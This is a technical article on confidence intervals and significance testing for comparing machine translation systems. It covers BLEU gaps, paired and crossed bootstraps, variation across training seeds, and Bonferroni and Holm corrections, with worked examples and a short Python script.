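Aliane, Semmar and Aliane (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Corpus-Driven Vocabulary Pruning*, shrank large multilingual models for English-Arabic translation by deleting the vocabulary entries that this language pair does not use, then fine-tuned them. They report a memory saving of 60% without loss in performance.

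Their scores for the models before fine-tuning show the effect of the deletion alone. On 1,500 segments of United Nations text, M2M100 went from 24.86 to 24.95 BLEU points and NLLB-200 went from 26.82 to 26.43. They give no interval for either gap. If the smaller NLLB-200 translates about 80% of the segments exactly as the original does, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the interval for its gap runs from about −0.8 to 0. That would support a claim of no loss with a margin of 1 point but not half a point. The real interval could be narrower or wider, and a paired bootstrap on the stored outputs would estimate it.

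### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Aliane and colleagues computed a confidence interval for the score of their best fine-tuned model and another for the score of OPUS-MT, a model built only for English-Arabic. Neither is an interval for the difference between the two scores.

| System | BLEU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned M2M100 | 42.04 | 40.87 to 43.22 |
| OPUS-MT | 44.59 | 43.20 to 45.98 |

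They correctly conclude that the difference is significant, but they base this on the intervals not overlapping. The printed intervals overlap by 0.02 points, so the difference would not be significant by that rule. The conclusion still holds because the rule is much stricter than a 5% test.

Two 95% intervals do not overlap only if the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of the half-widths, which is 1.96 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂) for standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂. In a test on two independent samples, the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). When the standard errors are equal, these thresholds are 3.92 and 2.77 standard errors. For the Arabic systems, the standard errors are about 0.60 and 0.71, which gives thresholds of 2.57 and 1.82 points. The measured gap is 2.55 points, so the intervals overlap slightly although the gap is significant. Even if the scores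 were independent, the p-value would be about 0.006, and a 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.7 to 4.4 points.

*Contrasting Diversity Values* reports 10,000 simulated comparisons in which the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and the 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time. Requiring that 95% intervals not overlap is therefore a strict test, with a Type I error rate of about 0.5% rather than 5%. The paper recommends 84% intervals for readers who want to judge by overlap at the 5% level.

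That advice fails when both systems translate the same sentences. Pairing shrinks the standard error of the gap but leaves each system's own interval unchanged. If the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.9, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is almost nine times its standard error. In the constructed example, the paired interval excludes zero once the gap reaches about 1.4 points, but the single-system intervals of ±2.1 points would overlap until it reached 4.2, so judging by overlap would miss every difference between those two values.

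Confidence intervals that do not overlap are a safe sign of a difference between two systems. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article about household health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals that do not overlap imply a p-value below 5%, but that overlapping intervals do not imply a p-value above 5%. The first rule also holds for paired scores, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed the sum of the two systems' standard errors.

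Aliane and colleagues also shifted their BLEU intervals to center them on the measured scores, because the resampled scores were lower on average. This bias should be tiny on 1,500 segments, so a visible difference suggests an extreme sentence or a script error.

### Rules of thumb for BLEU gaps

Many researchers skip the interval and compare the BLEU difference with a fixed threshold. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, examined the conventional wisdom that a gain of about 0.5 BLEU points is significant. On a German-English test set of 2,034 news sentences, the threshold for a p-value of 0.05 was about 0.28 points for related systems and 0.37 for unrelated ones. The paper's conclusion, as summarised in reading notes from ÚFAL, a language research institute in Prague, is that such rules are fairly accurate for a test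 set of a fixed size and domain, but the threshold falls as the test set grows.

In *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, Marie (2022) ran the paired bootstrap in sacreBLEU on every pair of systems within each of 21 translation directions, 185 systems in all. Every BLEU gap above 0.9 points was significant. This figure is higher than the thresholds of 0.28 and 0.37 partly because it is a worst case over many comparisons, while those describe typical pairs.

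These thresholds came from test sets of about 2,000 sentences, such as the WMT22 data that Kocmi and colleagues used. On 300 sentences, the standard error is about 2.6 times as large, so they rise by the same factor. The thresholds of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.9 points become about 0.7, 1.0 and 2.3.

The next table shows how often the measured gap between two equally good systems would exceed the original thresholds, in either direction, on a 300-sentence test set. It uses the standard errors from the earlier examples, 0.7 points for related models and 0.99 for clearly different systems.

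| Threshold in BLEU points | Related models | Clearly different systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 69% | 78% |
| 0.37 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 36% |
| 2.0 | 0.4% | 4% |

If a half-point difference were enough to declare a winner, about half of the comparisons between equal models would produce one. Even a 0.9-point rule would count the gap of −1.02 points in the Pnar study as a real difference, although its paired confidence interval includes zero.

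A threshold of 2 BLEU points works for ordinary outputs on 300 sentences. This agrees with another analysis by Marie, who, according to Kocmi and colleagues, concluded from the WMT 2020 and 2021 results that gaps below 2 points need a significance test. But no fixed threshold is safe for every test set. In the repeated-token experiment by Marie and colleagues, one broken sentence produced a gap of 6.8 points that was not significant. On 100 sentences, even ordinary outputs need a gap of more than 3 points for significance in a two-sided test.

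### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

In the planning example with 300 sentences, a measured gap between clearly different systems had to exceed about 1.6 BLEU points to be significant. If the true gap is smaller than that, any significant result overstates it. The next table gives the size of the overstatement for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| True gap | Chance that the test detects it | Average measured gap when it does |
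|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 26% | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 65% | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 92% | 3.2 |

The average in the last column barely changes as the true gap grows from 0.5 to 2 points. So a researcher who knows only that a model gained 2.2 points with *p* < 0.05 on 300 sentences cannot tell whether the true gain is trivial or substantial.

Card and colleagues call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. They also discuss Type S (sign) errors, in which a significant result favors the worse system. With a true gap of 0.5 points and the same threshold in both directions, about one significant result in nine would be a Type S error.

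A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in a measured gap, but it does not remove the bias that comes from reporting only gaps whose intervals exclude zero. When the true gap is 0.5 points, a measured gap of 2.1 with a standard error of 0.99 gives an interval from about 0.2 to 4.0, which contains the true gap. But about a third of the intervals that lie wholly above zero also lie wholly above 0.5, and so miss the true gap. Scoring both models on new sentences and reporting that gap, whatever its size, avoids this bias. Larger test sets reduce it: with 3,000 sentences, the average significant gap would be about 0.8 points instead of 2.1.

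### When to compute an interval

Some researchers doubt that significance tests are useful. *Machine Translation Weekly 94* (2021), a blog post about that year's WMT conference, describes a debate in which Kenneth Heafield argued that bootstrap tests are misleading because they ignore the randomness of training, and that every difference becomes significant with a large enough test set. Tom Kocmi replied that, in his data, significance tests on automatic metrics helped predict which system human judges would prefer. Heafield's side answered that treating every difference as real is a weak baseline, and that a common-sense threshold might work just as well as a test.

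Heafield is right about large test sets. Kocmi and colleagues later drew test sets of many sizes from the outputs of three pairs of WMT23 systems and scored them with CometKiwi, a neural metric. As the test set grew, the average gap stayed roughly constant while the p-value fell. They warn that a large enough test set can make an improvement statistically significant even if people would not notice it. However, the measured gap varied more on test sets of fewer than 500 segments, and a fixed threshold does not allow for that variation.

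An interval is therefore most useful on small test sets and for small gaps. The cut-offs in this table assume a *k* of up to 20, the highest value in the range described earlier for neural systems.

| Situation | Is an interval needed? |
|---|---|
| A few hundred sentences and a gap below about 3 points | Yes, because chance alone can easily produce such a gap |
| A published claim that one model is better | Yes, unless the gap is very large |
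| A choice between models that differ in cost or speed | Yes, because the size of the gain has to justify the cost |
| A claim that a cheaper model loses nothing | Yes, with a margin fixed in advance |
| A gap above about 5 points on 300 or more sentences | It adds little, once a check has ruled out an extreme sentence |
| Tens of thousands of sentences | It adds little, because almost any gap is significant and the question is whether it matters |
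| Two models with equal costs, and no claim to support | Optional, since the higher score is the best available guess |

With 30,000 sentences, for example, the standard error is about 0.1 points, and a gap of 0.2 is already significant.

An interval from one test set also cannot show whether a training method works, because another training run might score differently. *Statistical significance testing* recommends several training runs or a human evaluation, and says a significance test may be the best option when neither is feasible.

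#### What to report

A reader needs enough information to judge the gap and repeat the calculation:

- both scores, the gap and its paired 95% interval
- the name and size of the test set, and whether the program resampled sentences or documents
- the method and the number of resamples
- the sacreBLEU signature
- for closely related models, the number of sentences on which their outputs differ
- for a claim of no loss, the margin and the reason for choosing it

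All but the last two items fit in a few lines. For the constructed example, a report could read as follows, with the signature at the end: "On 300 sentences, model B scored 31.2 BLEU and model A 30.0. The gap was +1.2 (95% interval −0.2 to +2.6, paired bootstrap over sentences, 10,000 resamples). The test set is too small to show which model is better."

### What researchers do in practice

Published comparisons of translation systems often lack even a significance test. Marie and colleagues read 769 papers from the main language processing conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two systems. The share reporting a test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) gives the survey's figure for recent years as less than 30%. The survey counts any paper that ran a test without mentioning it as not testing.

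Most papers instead judged a gap by its size. Almost three quarters used BLEU with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied only on BLEU, ran no significance test, copied some of their scores from other papers without using sacreBLEU, and compared systems that used different data.

Marie and colleagues responded with a checklist of four questions, each worth one point:

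1. Does the paper use a better metric than BLEU, or a human evaluation?
2. Does it test for statistical significance?
3. Did the researchers compute the scores themselves, or at least make sure that copied scores are comparable?
4. If the paper claims that a method is better, did the systems use the same data?

They recommend a significance test whatever the size of the gap. The average score of the papers fell over the decade.

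The problem also occurs outside machine translation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror et al., 2018) examined the 2017 papers of a leading conference and a leading journal, and found that many did not test their results for statistical significance or used an unsuitable test.

Later evidence suggests little improvement. Cavalin and colleagues checked 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 and found that about 40, or roughly 12%, used bootstrap resampling for significance tests. The count excludes other tests, such as approximate randomisation, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier survey.

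A significance test reduces a result to "significant" or "not significant", so more testing would not solve every problem. In *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, Yves Bestgen compared five systems that classify the opinions in laptop reviews. BERT-SPC was significantly more accurate than MemNet, by almost 5 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.3 to 8 points, so the true advantage could be large or nearly negligible. Bestgen recommends comparing them again on new data, especially since MemNet is the smaller model.

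He also found two comparisons that differed in significance even though the lower ends of their intervals were almost identical. MemNet was significantly better than a third system, TD-LSTM, and the interval for that comparison began just above zero. A fourth system, ATAE-LSTM, was not significantly better than TD-LSTM, and the interval began just below zero.

A researcher can misuse an interval in the same way, by checking only whether it includes zero. Bestgen considers this the opposite of an interval's purpose. He wants researchers to decide how large a difference must be to matter, given what it takes to achieve it. When an interval includes zero, he suggests choosing the system on other grounds, such as its size.

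A researcher can easily compute a paired interval for two versions of their own model, but often can't do so for a competitor's system because its outputs may not be public. Bestgen therefore proposes that researchers publish their system's outputs whenever they report a score on a public test set, so that anyone can compute the interval for a later comparison.

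## Comparing fine-tuned models: variation between training runs

A paired interval for the BLEU difference applies only to the two models that produced the outputs. This is enough for choosing between two finished models, such as A and B in the constructed 300-sentence example. Showing that one fine-tuning method is better than another requires more evidence, because retraining with the same method produces a new model that will score somewhat differently even on the same sentences.

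The differences come from random choices during training. *MGhana-ST* (2026), which presents a speech translation dataset for Ghanaian languages, lists three: the starting values of the parameters, the order of the training batches, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A number called the seed controls all three. Many researchers fine-tune large models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Here the seed sets the starting values of the added matrices. Fixing the seed only selects one of the many models the training recipe could have produced, so the variation between seeds remains.

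### Hundreds of runs of the same system

Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured this variation on the statistical systems of the time. The last step in building these systems was tuning their weights on a development set. The optimiser searched partly at random, so it could stop at different weights each time. Most researchers ran it once per system and compared the results.

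Clark and colleagues ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-English systems. In each pair, earlier research suggested that system B was better than system A. They scored every run on the test set and used bootstrap resampling to estimate how much the scores depended on the choice of test sentences.

| System | Average BLEU | Standard deviation from the choice of test sentences | Standard deviation between optimiser runs |
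|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English A | 48.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Chinese-English B | 49.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| German-English A | 18.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| German-English B | 18.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For a single Chinese-English system, the choice of test sentences seems to affect the score about three times as much as the choice of optimiser run. The two effects are closer in size when comparing two systems, because both are scored on the same sentences and much of the test-set variation cancels. If the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.9 across test sets, the test-set part of the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The optimiser runs are independent, so their variation does not cancel, and their part would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

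Development set scores varied less, by 0.1 to 0.2 points for Chinese-English, so a researcher watching them would have had little warning of the variation on the test set.

Clark and colleagues then picked runs with high, median and low scores from each collection and computed p-values with approximate randomisation, to show what can happen when a researcher runs the optimiser once per system.

| Runs compared | Chinese-English | German-English |
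|---|---|---|
| A high, B low | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| A median, B median | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| A low, B high | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The same two systems could appear indistinguishable or clearly different, depending on which training runs were compared. The median runs did not differ significantly, although the averages over hundreds of runs leave little doubt that B was better on these test sets. For German-English, the true gap of 0.2 points is about the size of the variation between runs. By a normal approximation, if each system were trained once, the worse one would score higher about one time in five.

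To see how much repeated runs help, they drew five runs of each system at random, tested the difference, and repeated this 250 times. For Chinese-English, 95% of the p-values lay between 0.001 and 0.034. For German-English, the range was 0.001 to 0.38, and with 50 runs the upper end fell only to 0.33. They advised running the optimiser and the test at least three times, and more often for small effects. They recommended using the run with the median score when reading translations by hand.

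### Measurements on neural models

The optimiser in those experiments changed only a system's final weights, while fine-tuning a neural model can change millions of parameters, so the size of the variation may not carry over. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026), which presents a model for live speech translation between English and Chinese, reports one of the few recent measurements in BLEU points. It covers two versions of the model, each trained with three seeds on a tenth of the usual paired speech data because repeating the full training would have cost too much. The metric was ASR-BLEU, the BLEU score of an automatic transcript of the translated speech.

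The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.68 points. In one English-to-Chinese setting, the two versions scored 18.67 ± 0.19 and 14.16 ± 0.20, so three seeds were more than enough to confirm a gap of 4.5 points. Smaller gaps would be harder to confirm, because single runs of two equally good recipes, each with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, would differ by a point or more about 30% of the time.

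BLEU gaps of a point or less are common in comparisons of fine-tuning methods. *LLiMba* (2026) adapted a language model with 3 billion parameters to Sardinian and reports BLEU on 997 sentences from FLORES-200, with standard errors of 0.34 to 0.76 points for the fine-tuned versions. Two versions that differ only in the size of the added matrices scored 40.69 and 41.28 from Sardinian into English, a gap of 0.59 points. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.59 points about 40% of the time. From English into Sardinian, the same two versions scored 25.33 and 28.47, a gap of 3.14 points, which is unlikely to come from the random seed.

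Results on other tasks show that the variation between training runs has no general value. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on standard language understanding tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from about 0.3 percentage points on one task to 4.3 on another (variances of 0.07 and 18.2). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with different LoRA starting values and data orders, and scored each model on the same 1,000 items. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error for a benchmark of that size, which is about ±3.4 points. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for each recipe and task, and a value from another paper is at best a planning figure.

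#### Sampling at decoding time

Some systems choose words partly at random when they translate, so the same model can translate a sentence differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the system always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding.

*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) tested five language models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families at a range of temperatures. BLEU stayed nearly constant, while metrics that compare meaning fell at high temperatures. This result does not measure how much BLEU differs between two sets of translations sampled at the same temperature.

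Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that queries models over the internet, does not claim exact repeatability, because the provider controls the hardware and the batching of requests. The remaining variation should affect only the few items on which the model is almost undecided between two options. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, ran one model three times with greedy decoding and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks.

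*VANTAGE-Bench* varied the evaluation seed and kept the trained model fixed, so the small variation it reports does not show that retraining would change little. It also warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because repeated runs on the same items omit the larger error from the choice of items.

Scoring can also add randomness if a language model does it. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, scored sign language translations by whether a language model could answer questions from them. When they repeated the whole scoring process ten times on a German dataset, with new questions each time, a system's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.34 points. Resampling the test sentences gave 95% intervals of ±2.4 to ±2.7 points, equivalent to standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.4. BLEU is a fixed formula, so it adds no such noise.

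Random sampling during decoding affects each sentence separately, so lucky and unlucky translations tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences. An ordinary bootstrap already includes this variation because it resamples the translations along with the sentences. Randomness in training, however, affects all the sentences at once. If a run happens to produce a slightly worse model, every resample contains that model's output, so the confidence interval does not widen to reflect the variation between runs.

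### Adding the two kinds of variation

When the sentences and the training runs vary independently, their variances add. If recipe A has *R*_A runs whose scores have standard deviation *s*_A, and likewise for recipe B, the variance of the gap between the two average scores is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx V_{\text{test}} + \frac{s_A^2}{R_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{R_B}$$

where *V*_test is the square of the standard error from a paired bootstrap over sentences. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of software that detects faked videos, uses this formula with three seeds per training condition and 2,000 bootstrap resamples.

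In the constructed example, the standard error from the test set was 0.7 points. Suppose that each recipe also has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. With one run of each recipe, the standard error of the gap is √(0.49 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.0. The 95% interval for the gap of 1.2 points, previously (−0.17, 2.57), widens to (−0.75, 3.15). With five runs of each recipe, the standard error is 0.77, and if the average gap were still 1.2 points, the interval would be about (−0.3, 2.7).

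The next table extends the calculation to other test set sizes, with the same variation between runs.

| Runs of each recipe | 300 sentences | 1,200 sentences | 3,000 sentences | Unlimited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |

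The standard error cannot fall below 0.7 points with 300 sentences, however many runs are averaged, or below 0.71 with one run of each recipe, however large the test set. Detecting a true gap of 1 point with 80% power in a two-sided test requires a standard error of about 0.36. A researcher could reach that with 3,000 sentences and seven runs of each recipe, but would need about 100 runs of each with 1,200 sentences and could not reach it with 300.

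The limit of 0.7 is slightly too strict. Some sentences favor model B only because of one particular run, and averaging over runs reduces that part of the test-set error. The rest of the error comes from sentences that favor one recipe in every run, and only adding more sentences can reduce it.

#### Larger test sets make a single-run test more misleading

A test that resamples only sentences produces too many false positives when used to compare training recipes. In the constructed example, a gap above 1.37 BLEU points is significant at the 5% level, but single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by more than that in about 17% of comparisons.

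The problem is worse with 3,000 sentences. The bootstrap standard error falls to 0.22 points, so a gap of 0.43 is significant. The runs still vary by the same amount, and equal recipes would produce a significant gap in about 56% of comparisons. The test correctly detects a difference between the two models, but retraining them may make it disappear.

#### Estimating the variation from a few runs

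A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 BLEU points, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.26 to 3.1. With the same estimate from five runs, the interval is 0.30 to 1.4, and with ten it is 0.34 to 0.91.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* allows for this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the *t* distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution. With *a* = *s*_A²/*R*_A and *b* = *s*_B²/*R*_B, the number of degrees of freedom is

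$$\nu = \frac{(V_{\text{test}} + a + b)^2}{a^2/(R_A - 1) + b^2/(R_B - 1)}$$

With three runs and 300 sentences, the formula gives about 62 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.0, because most of the variance comes from the test set. With 3,000 sentences, it gives about 7 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.4.

Sometimes a researcher has the budget for several runs of only one or two recipes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can make language models misbehave, pools the seed variance from every condition with more than one run and applies it to the conditions with a single run. One run gives no estimate of variation, so this method assumes that those conditions vary as much between runs as the others do. The assumption is reasonable for recipes that differ only slightly, but riskier if one recipe uses much less training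 data or a much higher learning rate, since either could make its runs less stable.

*MGhana-ST* does not compute gaps between a recipe with three runs and a recipe with one, because such a gap mixes the effect of the recipe with the random variation from a single seed. The formula can handle unequal numbers of runs if the variances are borrowed. In the constructed example, five runs of A and one of B give a standard error of 0.89. A fixed model, such as a released one that nobody will retrain, has zero run variance.

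### Resampling runs and sentences together

The bootstrap can directly cover variation both between training runs and between test items. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which retrained the language model BERT with many seeds, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which draws seeds and test items separately, each with replacement. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) also resamples both. It first draws runs within each method, then draws one set of test items and applies it to every selected run of both methods.

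The script for the gap needs only a few changes. Each recipe now has several output files, one for each run:

```python
R = 5
runs_a = [counts(read(f"recipeA_run{i}.txt"), refs) for i in range(1, R + 1)]
runs_b = [counts(read(f"recipeB_run{i}.txt"), refs) for i in range(1, R + 1)]

gaps = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    drawn = rng.integers(0, n, n)
    scores_a = np.array([bleu(run[drawn]) for run in runs_a])
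    scores_b = np.array([bleu(run[drawn]) for run in runs_b])
    pick_a = rng.integers(0, R, R)
    pick_b = rng.integers(0, R, R)
    gaps.append(scores_b[pick_b].mean() - scores_a[pick_a].mean())

print("95% interval:", np.percentile(gaps, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The sentence numbers in *drawn* must be the same for all ten files. All the models translated the same 300 sentences, so a test set that happens to suit recipe B suits it in every run. Drawing new sentence numbers for each run would average out this luck and make the interval too narrow. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of systems that label parts of sentences, calls a bootstrap with a shared draw a crossed bootstrap, and accepts a claim only if the crossed bootstrap and a *t* interval over the seeds agree.

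The script draws runs of A and B independently, which is right if the runs are unrelated. If run 3 of both recipes starts from the same intermediate model, the two scores are related, and the script should draw the same run numbers for both by setting *pick_b* equal to *pick_a*. The Multi-Bootstrap also distinguishes these two cases.

With few runs, resampling them with replacement understates the variation between them. On average, it captures two thirds of the run variance with three runs and 80% with five. For three or four runs, the variance formula with the *t* multiplier is safer.

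#### What the interval covers

Different ways of resampling produce intervals for different claims, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

| What the program resamples | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Sentences only, with scores averaged over the runs | These particular models on new sentences |
| Runs only | New runs on these particular sentences |
| Sentences and runs | New runs on new sentences |

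*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) trained models with ten seeds and used the method in the first row. For each resample, it drew one set of test items for all models and averaged the scores over the seeds. This handles the shared test items correctly, but the seeds stay fixed, so the interval does not include the variation expected from a new set of ten runs. This omission matters less with ten runs than with three.

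*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long records from people and households, shows how much a confidence interval can depend on whether the seeds are resampled. With five seeds, one improvement measured +0.0037. Averaging over the seeds and resampling only households gave a 95% interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to +0.0128, more than twice as wide, and the paper reports the result as no effect.

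That paper also points out a limit of tests that use only the runs. With five pairs of runs, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the same recipe scores higher in every pair. At least six pairs are needed to go below 0.05.

### Why repeated runs are not new sentences

A tempting shortcut is to join the outputs of all the runs into one file, repeat the references to match, and run an ordinary paired bootstrap. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) did this in *You Are What You Train*, using sacreBLEU's paired bootstrap on English-German systems that use the preceding sentences as context. They trained each system with five seeds.

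One method hides random words in the current sentence during training to make the model rely on the context. With the lowest rate of hidden words, the model averaged 33.98 BLEU, against 33.93 for the baseline. The reported p-value for this 0.05-point gap is 0.045.

The joined file contains each sentence five times, so in the constructed example the program would treat 300 sentences as 1,500 independent ones and could estimate the standard error from the test set as 0.31 points instead of 0.7. The correct standard error for five runs of each recipe is 0.77 points. A two-sided 5% test on the joined file would then find a significant difference between equal recipes in up to 42% of comparisons. The underestimate is largest when each recipe does better on the same sentences in every run.

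The reported significance of the 0.05-point gap is not reliable. Because the bootstrap in sacreBLEU is in effect one-sided for such a result, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.10 even if the sentences in the joined file were independent. A p-value of 0.045 implies a standard error of about 0.03 points. If the same sentences favored the higher-scoring system in all five runs, the standard error from the test set would be √5 times as large, or about 0.07 points, without counting the variation between runs. The larger differences in the same study are less doubtful, such as the drop of about 0.3 BLEU points after further training on context-rich examples.

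A researcher who already has a joined file can use the block bootstrap to correct part of the calculation. If all five copies of a sentence carry the same document name, the program resamples them together, and the number of independent units returns to 300. This corrects the estimate of sampling error from the test set but leaves out the variation between runs.

### Per-seed tests and pooled results

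*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) reports results for each seed and for all seeds together. The researchers fine-tuned four language models on Arabic poetry, proverbs and cultural knowledge, and tested whether this improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The test sets were small, with 150 idioms, 198 proverbs and 180 cultural questions.

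For each model, training set, test set and seed, Attia and colleagues computed a paired bootstrap interval with 20,000 resamples and an exact McNemar test. The McNemar test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. It gives the probability of such an uneven split if each model were equally likely to be the one that answered each question correctly. Where fewer than ten answers differed between the models, they relied on the exact test instead of the bootstrap. Approximate randomisation serves the same purpose for BLEU.

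The results for single seeds varied widely. After fine-tuning on poetry, the LLaMA model improved on idioms by 10.0 percentage points with one seed (p = 0.008), 8.0 with another and 2.7 with the third. Only the first improvement was significant. Across all 72 tests of single seeds, five had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce three or four, so Attia and colleagues based their conclusions on the pooled results.

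To pool the results, they resampled questions, keeping the answers from all four models and all three seeds together for each question drawn. This avoids counting repeated answers as new questions. Only one of the eight pooled effects was significant. Fine-tuning on poetry improved accuracy on idioms by 2.33 points, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.28.

The three seeds may measure little training variation, however. Attia and colleagues describe them as seeds for shuffling the answer options, and it is unclear whether they also retrained the models for each one. The order of the options alone can change the score noticeably. Before any fine-tuning, one of their models, ALLaM, scored 86.0%, 82.7% and 83.3% on the idioms with the three seeds. The pooled interval also comes from resampling only the questions, so it does not apply to new training runs or other models.

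### Whether the average run is the right target

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, regards the seed as a setting to optimise, like the learning rate, and disagrees with the assumption behind averaging over seeds that a typical run matters most. He considers it risky to fix one seed for replicability, or to compare models by the scores they get when only the seed varies. He considers it safe to use seeds to select a good model, build an ensemble, or measure how sensitive a training method is to the seed.

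The best comparison depends on how people will use the recipe. If they will train it once, the average score across runs estimates what they will get, and the variance formula applies. If they will train five models and keep the one that does best on validation data, a fair comparison uses the best of five from each recipe, selected the same way, and a recipe with more variable runs may have an advantage. Giving one recipe five attempts and the other one would favor the first even if the two were equally good.

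## Many variants, reused test sets and later evaluations

Teams that fine-tune translation models usually train more than two versions. They may train twenty with different learning rates, data mixes or seeds, keep the one with the highest BLEU score, and compare it with a new model months later. The tests and intervals described so far apply to a single comparison that the researcher chose before seeing any scores. A researcher who chooses the comparison afterward is more likely to mistake chance differences for progress.

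### False findings among many comparisons

A test at the 5% level declares a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. With *k* independent comparisons between equal models, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

Riezler and Maxwell give the example of a competition with 15 systems, which has 105 pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level gives a 99.54% chance of at least one false finding. Their figure assumes independent comparisons, but the comparisons overlap because each system appears in 14 pairs. If the 15 systems are equally good and have independent errors of the same size, the chance is about 82%.

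A team with several variants usually compares each of them with the same baseline. If that baseline scores low on the test set by chance, every variant's gain looks larger than it is. False findings therefore tend to come in groups, and the chance of at least one is lower than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

| Variants compared with the baseline | Chance of a false finding, independent comparisons | Chance of a false finding, shared baseline |
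|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

The number of comparisons includes those the team ran but did not report. The error rate in the last row therefore applies to a paper that presents one significant gain out of twenty attempts.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.01, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, however the comparisons are related. Each gap then gets a 99% confidence interval instead of a 95% one. In the constructed example with 300 sentences, the interval for the gap of 1.2 points widens from (−0.17, 2.57) to (−0.60, 3.00).

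The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the *k* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Declare a difference only for the comparisons before it.

The p-values in this example are invented.

| Variant | p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
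|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.002 | Significant | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant |
| A | 0.011 | Significant | 0.01, not significant | 0.0125, significant |
| E | 0.020 | Significant | 0.01, not significant | 0.0167, not significant |
| B | 0.045 | Significant | 0.01, not significant | Not tested |
| D | 0.600 | Not significant | 0.01, not significant | Not tested |

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With a standard error of 0.7 points, a single comparison needs a measured gap of 1.37 points for significance. Bonferroni raises this to 1.80 points for five comparisons and 2.12 for twenty. The chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points falls from 57% with one comparison to 33% with five and 19% with twenty. Riezler and Maxwell warn that a correction can require unrealistically large differences, and they refer researchers to special tests for many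 comparisons, such as Tukey's. For five variants against one baseline, a method that accounts for the shared baseline would lower the threshold only from 2.58 to 2.51 standard errors. Making fewer comparisons lowers the threshold more. Five variants and a baseline form 15 pairs, but only the five gaps to the baseline matter if the question is whether to replace it.

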